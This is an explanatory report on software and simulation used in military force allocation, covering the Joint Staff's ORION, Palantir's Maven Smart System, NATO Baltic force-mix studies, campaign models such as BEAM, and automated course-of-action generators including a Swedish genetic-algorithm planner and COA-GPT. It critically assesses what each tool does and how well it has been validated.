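The people who write the risk statements have a stake in the result. A command loses little by asking for forces and faces the danger if it doesn't get them, while a service has to repair the equipment and keep its soldiers from quitting. Both sides can therefore report high risk without lying. No database can settle such a dispute, because the two risks have no common unit. A planner could assign points to them, as in the three-sector example, but the choice of points would then determine the answer.

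War on the Rocks argues that defence leaders often hedge by spreading forces thinly across the globe, because they can't supply forces for everything and lack the direction to set consistent priorities. This resembles putting two battalions on every stretch of a 100-kilometre front. Spreading forces may be easier to justify across regions than along a front, since even a small American unit can show an ally that the United States is committed, but it uses up units that could have formed a reserve.

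### What ORION does

ORION is the Joint Staff's decision support platform for this work. It combines data on units' capability, readiness, availability and employment (where a unit is and what it is doing), which the Joint Staff abbreviates to CRAE. These are the columns of the table above. Planners can use the data to check whether the services could meet a request and what they would have to give up elsewhere.

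Most of the data comes from the services. ORION grew out of the Global Force Management Data Initiative, a mandate to make the whole inventory of forces visible in one place, according to *ORION*, a brochure from the platform's developer, BigBear.ai. A database called the Global Laydown Server holds the structure of each service's forces. ORION's applications combine this data with other service records to show the current and future joint force. Planners can then draft and compare courses of action. In the invented case, they might move the 30th Battalion on screen and see which Pacific commitment would be left uncovered, and for how many months.

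DefenseScoop's *Joint Staff pursues 'major step forward' to enhance ORION force management platform* reports that ORION began as a web prototype in the early 2010s. At the time, the department had no standard way to see all its forces or judge whether a plan was feasible, and the relevant data sat in separate systems. ORION now also displays munitions worldwide and supports crisis analysis. In April 2025, the outlet reported that BigBear.ai, which had worked on the platform for about nine years, had received a noncompetitive $13.2 million contract to modernise it and add AI.

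Both accounts describe software that shows planners the consequences of options they are considering. Neither mentions a search for the best allocation, such as an integer programme performs. Leaving out that search seems sensible, because it would require officials to score Europe against the Pacific, and those officials disagree.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well ORION works. BigBear.ai says ORION replaced a disjointed process that depended on antiquated systems and a lot of manpower. That may be true, but the company has an interest in saying so and gives no figures for time saved or errors avoided. It told DefenseScoop that it cannot disclose details of the platform.

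### Predicting the cost of a deployment

The table omits the state of each battalion two years after the decision, which would be the hardest entry to fill in. A deployment uses up engine hours, delays maintenance and takes soldiers away from training courses, and the effects can appear long after the unit comes home. If the Army says that sending the 10th Battalion now will leave it unfit later, the Secretary has little to check the claim against.

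In 2022, the Pentagon's readiness office was developing the Readiness Decision Impact Model, a tool for estimating how deployment decisions affect later readiness. Myers (2022), in *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness*, gives the example of estimating how extending a squadron's deployment now would affect its maintenance in two years. Staff could take weeks to gather the necessary data from hundreds of databases. The model was supposed to gather it and produce an estimate in minutes. Officials could already predict effects within the current budget year reasonably well, but they had no algorithm for tracing chains of effects beyond it, such as a late return that delays repairs and so postpones the next unit's departure.

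The office's promise of speed is easier to test than its promise of useful two-year forecasts. Testing a forecast means waiting two years and comparing it with what happened. Even then, if leaders responded to a forecast of damage by bringing the squadron home, the predicted damage never occurred, so nobody can directly check the forecasts that mattered most. Testers can partly get around this by giving the model only the data from, say, 2018 and asking it to predict 2020. That works only if the department kept its original records, without later corrections.

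### The digital orders book

The Secretary's Orders Book is the set of proposed deployment orders that the Joint Staff submits to the Secretary for decision. The Digital Secretary's Orders Book runs on Maven Smart System, a data and AI platform built by Palantir. US commands use the platform, and NATO has its own version. According to the 2026 manual, the digital book uses AI to help develop courses of action and analyze sourcing and risk.

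Using AI for sourcing and risk analysis gives it more influence over the decision than a database of unit locations would have. Sourcing analysis produces the list of units that senior officers discuss, and risk analysis shapes how they discuss them. The Secretary still decides, but will rarely choose an option that was eliminated earlier.

Neither the Joint Staff nor Palantir has published which models perform these functions, how they were tested or how often their output is wrong. "Uses AI" could mean several things. A program might filter the records for suitable units, which will usually give correct results if the records are correct. A statistical model trained on past deployments might score the risk of each option, and so repeat past allocation patterns in new decisions. Or a language model might summarize the commands' risk statements, which it can get wrong even when every record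 is correct, for instance by omitting the condition that made a risk acceptable.

The Joint Staff could test the sourcing function in peacetime by rerunning several hundred old requests with the data available at the time. It could then count the proposed units that the service would have had to refuse and the suitable units that the software missed. Testing the risk analysis would be harder, because a deployment that ended without a crisis may have been safe or just lucky.

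### Maven's spread

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system as an output of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply machine learning to intelligence. It was not originally a tool for allocating forces. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates its first experiment with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to August 2020 and says the experiment did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps selected and struck targets. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026. The US Marine Corps contracted for it within five months of a request from its operating forces.

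Funding for Maven then grew quickly. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, about a hundred times the value of the ORION contract (DefenseScoop, 2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request included over $1.5 billion for that year alone to widen access to the system, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. This was part of a request of more than $2 billion for command-and-control software and engineering support at the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau.

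On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with stable funding. DefenseScoop (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. The memo also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with imagery and maps, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The move suited a system whose use was spreading beyond intelligence. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September the department was using Maven for logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, and that it had replaced six to ten older data-analysis systems.

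The orders book is attractive because a planner could see a unit's readiness, its supplies and the situation in the region on one platform, but it would make the Pentagon dependent on one supplier and one set of records. Staffs wasted time reconciling separate systems, but a disagreement between two systems was sometimes the first sign that one of them was wrong.

### Why 20 people did not replace 2,000 allocators

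In the best-known comparison involving Maven, a team of 20 at XVIII Airborne Corps used the system in 2022 to handle targeting work that had required about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Sensors, communications and staff methods also changed over those 19 years, so the software doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, a large gain is believable for this kind of work.

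Targeting means finding something to hit, confirming what it is, matching it to a weapon and passing the order to a unit that can fire. Staffs may do this hundreds of times a day, and much of the work is moving information from one screen to another. Most of the input comes from sensors and is already digital. Staffs also learn fairly soon whether the strike hit.

Global allocation has little of this. The decisions are fewer and take months, and much of that time is spent on negotiation between headquarters that want the same battalion. If software cut the staff work on the invented request from three weeks to an hour, the Army would still have four battalions, none of them suitable, ready and free at the same time. Faster staff work would be useful, particularly in a crisis, because the staff could compare ten options instead of two, but it would not improve anything the Secretary cares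 about a hundredfold.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that gains on the scale of "20 for 2,000" are possible outside targeting, in resupplying artillery units with ammunition and in the joint air tasking cycle, which plans each day's air missions. These gains are a forecast because the proposed tools do not exist yet.

Air tasking is the closer of the two to force allocation. The cycle starts 72 hours before the missions fly. Staff settle the target list by 36 hours before, match aircraft and weapons to the targets by about 24 hours before, and issue the order 12 hours before. Software could do much of the matching, because it is mathematically the same problem parcel companies solve when they assign packages to vans. But the planners start with a ranked list of targets and a known pool of aircraft already given to their command. Global allocation is the argument over which command gets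 which forces. The Secretary also has no measure of success comparable to a parcel company's count of late deliveries.

### The data problem

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle in both of their cases is getting the data, which is a bigger job than writing the software. Much of the data the tools need exists only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designed for itself. People at nearly every command they visited joked about how heavily their decisions depended on Microsoft Office.

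Over two decades, the US military has become good at sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units in close to real time. It has made little progress with more routine information, such as how much ammunition a depot holds, whether a truck has a driver or which spare parts are within reach. A commander can therefore see a squadron's location on a map but not what the squadron can do.

One of their examples concerns a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. The squadron seems able to do the job, but pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile. If the qualifications are in a file at the squadron, the software can't determine whether the plan is possible, and somebody has to phone the squadron to ask.

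The war with Iran exposed a similar gap. Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession, but Defense One reports that the department needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

Global allocation can tolerate some of this better than a daily air plan can, because choosing a battalion for October does not usually require knowing every soldier's qualifications, and there is time to make the phone call. The Joint Staff nevertheless describes much the same problem. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2025 that planners spent a disproportionate amount of time gathering and processing data, which left little for planning. The spokesperson said ORION and its coming updates would let planners collect the data rapidly, but this was still a prediction more than ten years after the first prototype. Myers reported the same complaint in 2022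 from Kimberly Jackson, the official responsible for force readiness, who described the department's data as an ocean, all of it in separate silos.

The nomination process usually catches units wrongly listed as available but often misses units wrongly excluded. Suppose ORION lists the 20th Battalion as ready when it is short of crews. The planners propose it, the Army objects, and the error is found before the battalion deploys. Now suppose the 20th finished its training last week but its record still shows a shortage of crews. The software drops the battalion from the list, the staff sends the tired 10th, and quite possibly nobody learns that there was a better choice. Automation would make this problem worse if planners stopped asking the services about excluded units. That would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

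Units have reasons to withhold their data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that data owners worry that outsiders will misread their figures, use them without knowing their limits or find mistakes in them. Both authors consider these worries reasonable but think owners should help design the systems that use the data rather than withhold it. A unit that reports itself ready also makes itself easier to send, which gives it a reason not to be candid about its readiness. A better data feed would deliver its reports faster but would not remove that reason.

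The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review of 2006 called for common data standards and better sharing, including of personnel data, and further directives followed. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to enforce the department's data rules, and told the services to keep catalogues of what data they hold and how to access it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that support from the top has never been stronger. After 20 years of similar instructions, a better sign of progress would be that planners can look up the 20th Battalion's trained crews without telephoning the battalion.

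## Simulating the force mix for NATO's eastern flank

NATO has to decide much of its force allocation years before a crisis, because a brigade that isn't near the Baltic states when a war starts may arrive too late to matter. Governments also have to decide what to buy for the region. The resulting combination of units and weapons is called a force mix. One mix might have two tank brigades and little artillery, while another might have one tank brigade and many rocket launchers and drones. Analysts compare mixes in simulations because they can't try several in a real war.

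### The MITRE and Atlantic Council study

In 2025 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, completed the NATO Force Mix Analysis. MITRE's *Overview of NATO Force Mix Analysis*, a summary from that February, said the study would produce force designs for 2025 to 2030. It would identify which force mixes around the Baltic states would best deter Russia, include what Finland and Sweden could contribute, and work out which capabilities gave the most benefit for their cost. MITRE called the study a proof of concept.

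The final report, *NATO 2027* (Lee, Michta and colleagues, May 2025), covers a scenario in which Russia launches an offensive in the Baltic region by 2027 and American help is limited or late. Lee and colleagues treat the first 72 hours as critical, because Russia would try to seize territory and infrastructure before NATO could react. They conclude that NATO without the United States is still superior on paper, but lacks the logistics and integration to match Russian mass and speed near the border. They recommend combining long-range precision weapons with drone swarms, linking sensors to weapons across all the services, and using obstacles to funnel attackers into prepared killing areas. They also recommend camouflaged forward positions and strikes on the Russian engineers who would open routes through the obstacles.

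The report calls these findings "initial insights" and gives no numbers for any of them. Its text does not list the units on either side, describe the mixes compared, name the simulation tools or define the measure used to rank the mixes. A defence minister could not learn from it whether a second tank brigade did more for the defence than the same money spent on drones, which is the main question for a force-mix study. The recommendations are sensible, but someone who had followed the war in Ukraine could have written most of them without a simulation. The Atlantic Council's edition, *For NATO in 2027, European leadership will be key to deterrence* (Lee, Michta and colleagues, 2025), also raises the question of whether NATO could sustain 30 days of combat without American transport, but does not answer it.

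Some of the missing figures may be classified, but the complaint is an old one. In *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996) urged critical peer review of such models and broader disclosure of methods and results. In February 2026, MITRE hosted a panel on the same region. The first question on its flyer, *A Conversation on NATO’s Competitiveness* (2026), was which capabilities would matter most there in the next one or two years.

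MITRE describes its method as modelling and simulation. The final report presents AI as something NATO should acquire, for example to predict the outcomes of different courses of action. A simulation runs on written rules instead of patterns learned from examples, so an outsider could find its mistakes by reading the rules, if somebody publishes them.

### How a campaign simulation compares forces

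*BEAM* (Gallagher, Comar and Sturgeon, 2024) gives an unusually full account of one such program, the Bilateral Enterprise Analysis Model, which the US Department of Defense funds and offers to NATO countries. The model has no connection to the MITRE study, but it follows the usual steps.

1. Analysts write a scenario, which states who attacks, where, what each side wants and what counts as success. In BEAM, each side has a weighted list of goals for every phase of the war.
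2. They enter the order of battle, meaning the units on each side, where they start and when reinforcements arrive. Fuel, runways and ports go in as well, because aircraft without fuel cannot fly.
3. The program moves the forces and calculates losses. BEAM does this one day at a time, using a database of nearly a million possible missions. An air attack might have a 50% chance of costing the attacker nothing, a 30% chance of costing a tenth of the aircraft and a 20% chance of costing a fifth, for an average loss of 7%.
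4. The analysts repeat the campaign many times, since one run could be a fluke.
5. They change the force mix, leave everything else alone and run it all again. The difference between the two sets of results is the estimated effect of the change.

A small invented case shows why the fourth step matters. A forward brigade can hold for four days. Its reinforcements take three days with a probability of 50%, five days with 30% and seven days with 20%, which averages 4.4 days. The brigade loses in a single run that uses the average, but it holds in half of repeated runs that draw arrival times from these probabilities. Now suppose that mines and drones let the brigade hold for six days. The single run changes from defeat to success, while the share of repeated runs in which the brigade holds rises from 50% to 80%.

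The established American campaign models, such as the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM), track individual units and platforms. The contractor SPA's data sheet, *The Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM)*, lists finding the right size of force among the model's uses. According to Gallagher and colleagues, changes to models this detailed can take months. BEAM tracks only how many assets of each type are in each large region, and finishes a campaign in about 15 minutes on a laptop. It also runs a set of cases for each day instead of simulating the whole war repeatedly. By default, it takes four levels of strength for each side, runs all 16 combinations for one day, merges the results and starts the next day with 16 new cases.

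In BEAM, each side plans from its own, possibly mistaken, picture of the enemy and adapts over a few rounds by choosing the best reply to the other's latest plan. This resembles the learning method for Colonel Blotto games. Adapting plans can greatly change the outcome, even when the forces on both sides stay the same. In a notional example, an attacker tries to occupy a neighbouring country, and its first plan succeeds 34% of the time. When the attacker settles for less damage to the defender's air-defence radars before moving on, its success rate rises to 76%. When the defender then strikes the attacker's radars or aircraft, that rate falls to 6%. These strikes destroy very little, but the attacker has to divert forces to defend against them.

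This effect can influence any comparison of force mixes. If analysts give every mix the same plan, a mix can lose because the plan doesn't suit it. The result also depends on how analysts define success. The attacker in that example had at most 22 days for its four phases. When Gallagher and colleagues ran the scenario with longer phases, an attacker who bombarded first succeeded every time, in about 27 days. A study that ended the simulation after three weeks would have recorded many of those wars as successful defences. That cutoff might be right for NATO, but only if reinforcements arrive in the fourth week.

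Gallagher and colleagues say their results have "face validity", meaning that events unfold roughly as experts expect, but acknowledge that proper validation has yet to be done. They took their initial loss data from an existing American war game, so BEAM inherits that game's assumptions. They recommend using BEAM to narrow the options before a more detailed study.

### A Baltic comparison with published numbers

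*Fighting Russia?* (Wermeling, 2018) gives the details that *NATO 2027* omits, but for an earlier period. It uses equations by Stephen Biddle, who led the 1991 study of thin fronts. In the simulation, Russia attacks Estonia and Latvia after a hasty mobilisation and has a week to break through. Half of NATO's troops are in reserve and move at 20 kilometres a day. Two of the five scenarios allow a force-mix comparison because they set the same Russian force, a generous estimate for 2020, against a smaller and a larger NATO force. The larger one has three more Baltic battalions, another armoured brigade and somewhat newer weapons. "Exposed" refers to the share of forward troops without good cover and concealment.

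| Depth of the defence | Forward troops exposed | Smaller NATO force | Larger NATO force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10%, 25% or 40% | Russia breaks through | Russia breaks through |
| 30 km | 10% | Holds, with less than 1 km to spare | Holds, with 9 km to spare |
| 30 km | 25% | Russia breaks through | Holds, with 5 km to spare |
| 30 km | 40% | Russia breaks through | Russia breaks through |
| 50 km | 10%, 25% or 40% | Holds | Holds |

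The extra troops change the outcome in one of the nine combinations of depth and exposure. Deepening the defence from 10 to 50 kilometres changes it at every level of exposure, with or without them. The extra brigade mostly provides a margin for error, which is useful because troops on short notice may not dig in as well as planners hope. A deeper defence also gives up territory. With the larger force and a 50-kilometre defence, Russia still takes between 22 and 33 kilometres of Estonia or Latvia before it stops.

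The model is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result and it gives no probabilities. A defence that holds with less than a kilometre to spare could about as easily have failed. Wermeling also assumes that the two air forces cancel each other out. The equations measure technology by the average age of tanks, aircraft, armoured vehicles and anti-tank weapons, and leave out small drones. The table is therefore a poor forecast of a war today, but anyone who disagrees with it can see which assumption to change.

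### Brigades in place and brigades on the way

In that model, NATO's troops are ready when the attack begins. RAND's 2016 war games suggested that about seven brigades, three of them heavy armoured, could prevent Russia from quickly overrunning the Baltic states if they, too, were in place at the start and had air and artillery support. That force would not be enough for a sustained defence or for retaking lost ground.

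The allied presence is uneven, as the Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit* (2026) shows. Germany is building up a tank brigade in Lithuania that should be operational by the end of 2027, though equipment shortages and disputes over who pays for housing may delay it. Latvia has a Canadian-led brigade, but 13 countries contribute to its third combat battalion and supporting units, which complicates command. Estonia has a single British-led battalion group. In 2026 the United States announced that it was recalling an armoured infantry brigade from Germany. It also cancelled a deployment to Poland, then reversed that decision.

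These forces supplement the three countries' own armies, which rely heavily on mobilisation. Estonia has about 7,100 active troops and 41,200 reservists, according to *Annual Battle Readiness on the Eastern Flank*, a study by the think tank Globsec (Filkászová, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026). An order of battle that lists all 48,300 on the first day would overstate the defenders' strength.

Globsec omits detailed deployment timelines because they are classified, so the public figures for how quickly other forces could arrive come from models. New Eastern Europe's *Zero margins* (2026), by the advisory firm Dragoman Praxis, simulates a Baltic war without the United States or Turkey. In the simulation, Russia has three brigades on the border within three days, while European NATO needs at least five days. Russian heavy armour arrives on day 2 and NATO's on day 7. Across 1,000 runs, 35% ended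 in stalemate, 30% in NATO retaking all its territory, 25% in a ceasefire and 10% in a full Russian victory.

With 1,000 runs, chance alone could move the 35% by about three points either way, and more runs would reduce only that uncertainty. Dragoman Praxis gives no source for the arrival times, and if NATO's armour took four days or twelve, all the percentages would change. The firm says the program refined its estimates of readiness and delay after each simulated run, but a simulated run contains no new information about how long a real train takes. The firm also used its own judgement to set each country's willingness to send troops. It simulated only one NATO force, so the results can't show which addition would help most.

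Filkászová and colleagues are more useful on what causes the delays. Many bridges and tunnels cannot take heavy armoured vehicles, border permits differ from country to country, and some governments need parliamentary approval each time allied troops cross. Germany, the main route east, signed a €68 million contract in 2023 that reserved 343 flat railway wagons and two train slots a day for NATO's rapid reaction force. It cut the contract to €50 million in 2024, although NATO's newer plans require far more transport. Rail Baltica, which will connect the Baltic states to Poland on the European track gauge, was due in 2030. Breaking Defense's *‘Clear divide’ in military readiness for countries on NATO’s eastern flank* (2026) reports that the Latvian part is now more likely to open around 2035. A Globsec researcher told Breaking Defense that the serious gap in many of these countries is sustainment,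 meaning maintenance and supply once fighting starts.

Delays like these are awkward to simulate because they hit many units at once. Suppose each of five battalions has a 20% chance of arriving late. If the program draws the delays independently, all five are late about once in 3,000 runs. If all five depend on one bridge that has a 20% chance of being closed, they are all late in one run out of five. Both versions average one late battalion per run, so an analyst who checks only the average will not notice the difference.

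### A first line without soldiers

NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is meant to stop an attack before those reinforcements are needed. The US Army's command for Europe and Africa and NATO's land command developed it after a series of war games exposed weaknesses in the alliance's posture, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group. It is a concept for carrying out NATO's existing regional plans with sensors, drones, cheap munitions and a shared data network. It calls for 50 capabilities, and the top five include a command network with AI, a permanent network of sensors, and uncrewed weapons that can replace some of the missing artillery and troops.

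The concept's most distinctive part is a zone along the border where only machines operate. Sensors would detect an attack, and drones, ground robots and long-range weapons would strike the attackers before they reached any soldiers. In the terms of Wermeling's table, the zone would add depth and reduce exposure without more troops, and commanders could hold a larger share of their brigades in reserve. The concept still requires combat-ready brigades behind the zone.

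It may also ease a political problem with defending in depth. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told Defense News that Estonia's position is "no Russian boots on our territory", and that the killing zone could conceivably lie on the Russian side of the border. A defence that gives up 22 kilometres is hard to reconcile with that position. But to use a zone on the Russian side, the defenders would need permission to fire across the border very early in a crisis, and NATO members already differ on whether a sensor may trigger a weapon automatically.

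NATO began trials in Lithuania in September 2025, where German troops worked with ground robots and counter-drone equipment. A trial in Finland that December focused on connectivity. In 2026 Latvia's Mechanised Infantry Brigade used ground robots in the exercise Crystal Arrow. Defense News, whose travel costs NATO paid, reports what officers thought of the idea but gives no measurements, such as how many robots survived or how long their radio links lasted under jamming. Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command said that experiments were still establishing how wide the zone should be, which depends on the terrain. He added that the result would depend on how many systems each side had and how well those systems and the countermeasures worked.

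A campaign simulation would need those three numbers to estimate how many battalions the zone replaces. One public figure comes from a war game organised by Helsing, which makes the HX-2 strike drone. UNITED24 Media's *War Games Show How 12,000 AI Drones Could Shatter Russia’s Baltic Invasion* reports that in the game, Russia lost more than a third of its attacking troops in ten days when Lithuania had the HX-2. Helsing sells the drone, so NATO should get loss rates from its own trials before it moves a brigade based on that result.

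### NATO's Maven in exercises

NATO's version of Maven Smart System has a more modest documented role in this area than its use in American commands might suggest. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (May 2026) describes how staff use it to prepare and run exercises. A large exercise needs many scripted events, such as a blocked port or an attack on a headquarters, which experienced planners normally write by hand. Maven can draft a storyline and events for them to edit. A second tool proposes how the opposing force should respond to the participants' moves.

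By then the Joint Force Training Centre, one of NATO's two main exercise centres, had tried the system in the exercise Loyal Leda 2026. A small team gave an AI agent the exercise documents and had it help generate events during the unscripted phase. The centre's staff were also helping to develop content for Steadfast Duel 2026. Plans to use Maven to generate content for Loyal Leda 2027, and to measure whether any of this works better than the old method, had not yet been carried out.

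None of these tasks involves dividing forces between sectors or choosing reinforcements. Colonel Kevin Rafferty of the Joint Warfare Centre, the other exercise centre, describes a wider introduction of the system across NATO's operational command to speed up decisions and reduce staff work. He gives no example of a plan that the system changed.

The exercise tools could still affect where NATO puts its troops, because commanders revise their plans after seeing them fail. BEAM's defender cut the attacker's chances from 76% to 6% by doing something the attacker's plan had not allowed for. An opponent in an exercise is valuable because it can do the same, but software that proposes credible moves may favour the ones a staff already expects. The measures under consideration mostly cover speed and workload, such as how long it takes to write events and how often planners can reuse them, while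 experts judge whether the enemy's actions are believable. NATO could also give the same defensive plan to the software and to a team of experienced officers, and count how many of the plan's weak points each finds.

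## Algorithms that generate plans for ground units

Campaign simulations mostly compare plans that analysts have drawn up. Since the 1990s, armies have also experimented with programs that draw up the plans themselves. In 1998 C. C. Hayes and J. Schlabach described FOX-GA, a planning aid that produced new plans by recombining earlier ones. The US Army funded another early planner, CADET, which takes about 20 seconds on a laptop to expand a commander's outline of 2 to 20 tasks for a brigade or division into as many as 500 timed actions.

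*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of CADET in which nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans without knowing how they had been made. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and human plans 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including light editing by a retired officer, while a staff of three or four normally needs two to eight hours. The judges only read the plans, so the test shows that CADET's plans looked like a staff's work, but not whether they would have succeeded in combat. CADET also needed a commander to supply the basic idea for a plan, which newer programs try to produce themselves.

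### Turning a deployment into data

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that generates plans for placing the platoons of a mechanised battalion, whose infantry ride in armoured vehicles. In the test scenario, 16 enemy platoons advance west along several roads across Rådmansö, on the Swedish coast near Norrtälje. The researchers marked 14 areas along these roads, called boxes, where a fight could take place. A plan assigns each defending platoon to one box. There are about 289 billion possible plans for ten platoons and about two billion billion for 16.

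The program judges a plan by simulating the battle. The defenders drive from a common starting point to their boxes at 30 kilometres an hour. If a platoon runs into the enemy on the way, the program removes it and penalises the plan heavily. The attackers follow fixed routes and pass through empty boxes. When they reach an occupied one, they fight until one side is beaten.

The outcome of a fight depends first on the force ratio. Each platoon has a combat value equal to a sixteenth of its battalion's. The battalion values are based on US Army planning figures, in which a battalion with American M2 infantry vehicles counts as 1.0, one with Russian BMP-3s as 0.65 and one with 51 T-80 tanks as 1.28.

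The type of attack and defence matters as well, and the program derives it from the arrival times. Defenders who reach a box well ahead of the enemy fight a deliberate defence, those with less time fight a hasty one, and two sides that arrive together fight a meeting engagement. A table gives the losses for each combination. These are its figures for a deliberate defence against a deliberate attack:

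| Defender's strength to attacker's | Defender loses | Attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 to 1 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 to 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 to 1 | 10% | 60% |

The program applies the table repeatedly until one side falls to 30% of its original strength and drops out. Suppose a force attacks an equal force that has dug in. After the first round, the defender has 85% of its strength left and the attacker 60%, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Interpolating between the table's rows gives second-round losses of about 13% of the defender's remaining strength and about 50% of the attacker's. This leaves the defender with about 74% of its original strength and the attacker with just below 30%, so the attacker drops out. In a meeting engagement, the same forces would each lose 10% a round, so arriving early enough to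 dig in wins a fight that would otherwise be even.

The program calculates how long a fight lasts by dividing the length of the box by the speed at which the attacker could advance through it. In the table it uses, a mechanised division facing a prepared defence advances 2 kilometres a day at near-equal strength and 7 kilometres a day with an advantage of between 2.26 and 3 to 1. Crossing a one-kilometre box would take 12 hours at the slower rate and about three and a half hours at the faster. The rate of advance is not part of the score, but it affects which platoons can reach a fight before it ends.

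When the battle is over, the program scores the plan, and a lower score is better:

```
score = 1.1 × attacker's remaining combat value
      − 0.2 × defender's remaining combat value
```

The two weights reflect a military judgement that letting one fresh BMP-3 platoon through is as bad as losing about three and a half M2 platoons. Schubert and colleagues count any score below zero as a victory, but such a score does not quite guarantee one, because four intact M2 platoons outweigh a single BMP-3 platoon that has broken through. A commander guarding a port or a headquarters might prefer an absolute rule that nothing gets through.

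### One round of the search

The program starts with 256 plans, chosen to spread evenly across the possibilities, and improves them in rounds. A much smaller, invented example has three platoons, four boxes (A to D) and room for only four plans. Plan CCA puts the first two platoons in box C and the third in box A. Each defending platoon is worth 1 and the attackers are worth 4 in total.

The program ranks the four old plans and draws from them at random, giving the best a 40% chance and the next three 30%, 20% and 10%. Weak plans stay in the draw because one part of a weak plan may be useful.

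Say the draw picks CCA. The program moves one randomly chosen platoon to another box, usually a nearby one, which gives CCB. It also draws two parents, BBD and CCA, and tosses a coin for each platoon to decide which parent's box to copy. This step, called crossover, gives BCD. The program then simulates both new plans and keeps the best four of the six.

| Plan | Origin | Attackers left | Defenders left | Score | Result |
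|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCB | New, by moving one platoon | 0 | 1.5 | −0.30 | Kept |
| CCA | Old | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | Kept |
| BBD | Old | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Kept |
| BCD | New, by crossover | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 | Kept |
| ABC | Old | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.10 | Dropped |
| DDD | Old | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.80 | Dropped |

DDD loses no defenders and still comes last, because every attacker drives past them.

The real program uses the first method for 40% of new plans and a genetic algorithm for the rest. The genetic algorithm creates 95% of its plans by crossover and 5% by mutation, which moves one platoon to another box chosen uniformly at random. The program simulates 12 plans at a time on 12 processor cores and stops after 17 consecutive batches in which no new plan enters the best 40. With ten platoons, that happens after about 4,500 plans. Integer programming can prove that a plan is the best available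 under its assumptions, but this search cannot, because it leaves nearly all of the 289 billion plans untested.

### What the Swedish program found

Seven defending platoons were enough to stop the 16 attackers, who had an advantage of about 1.7 to 1 by the program's combat values. The best plan put one infantry platoon forward in box 8 to delay the enemy, five more in box 12 for the main defence, and the only tank platoon in box 14.

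Seven platoons is a bare minimum. When the researchers sorted the plans for seven platoons into 51 groups of similar plans, only two groups contained any that won. With ten platoons, many more groups did. The grouping is also meant to help the commander choose. A list of the ten highest-scoring plans might show nearly the same deployment ten times, with only one platoon moved, whereas the best plan from each group gives the commander distinct alternatives. Schubert and colleagues worry that a commander who sees only one recommendation can do little except accept or reject it, and may ignore the system.

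The program also replans during the simulated battle. When the defenders win a fight, it splits the surviving platoons into random groups, sends each group to a random box and simulates what follows. It tries up to 40 alternatives per surviving platoon and continues with the best one. The program therefore favors starting positions that allow good second moves. These second moves are probably unrealistically good, because the program already knows which road every attacker will take next.

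In a real operation, the staff would enter the new positions and run the search again. A run with ten platoons takes about seven and a half minutes, during which a platoon moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels nearly four kilometres. The staff could stop the search early and use the best plan found so far. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether results from an earlier run could speed up the next one.

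### Planning with a language model

COA-GPT, from the US Army's research laboratory, generates plans with a language model instead of a search. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracts from military doctrine, a description of the mission and terrain, and the exact position of every unit on both sides. Within seconds, the model produced several courses of action, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every unit. Users could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

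Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4% lower than a human expert's but higher than those of earlier programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods.

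The comparison between COA-GPT and the expert is imperfect because each had an advantage. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start. But the highest-scoring versions of COA-GPT had received two rounds of advice that the researchers wrote beforehand. The researchers told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation and to split the ground force between the two enemy artillery units. Part of the improvement therefore reflects how well the model follows good tactical advice.

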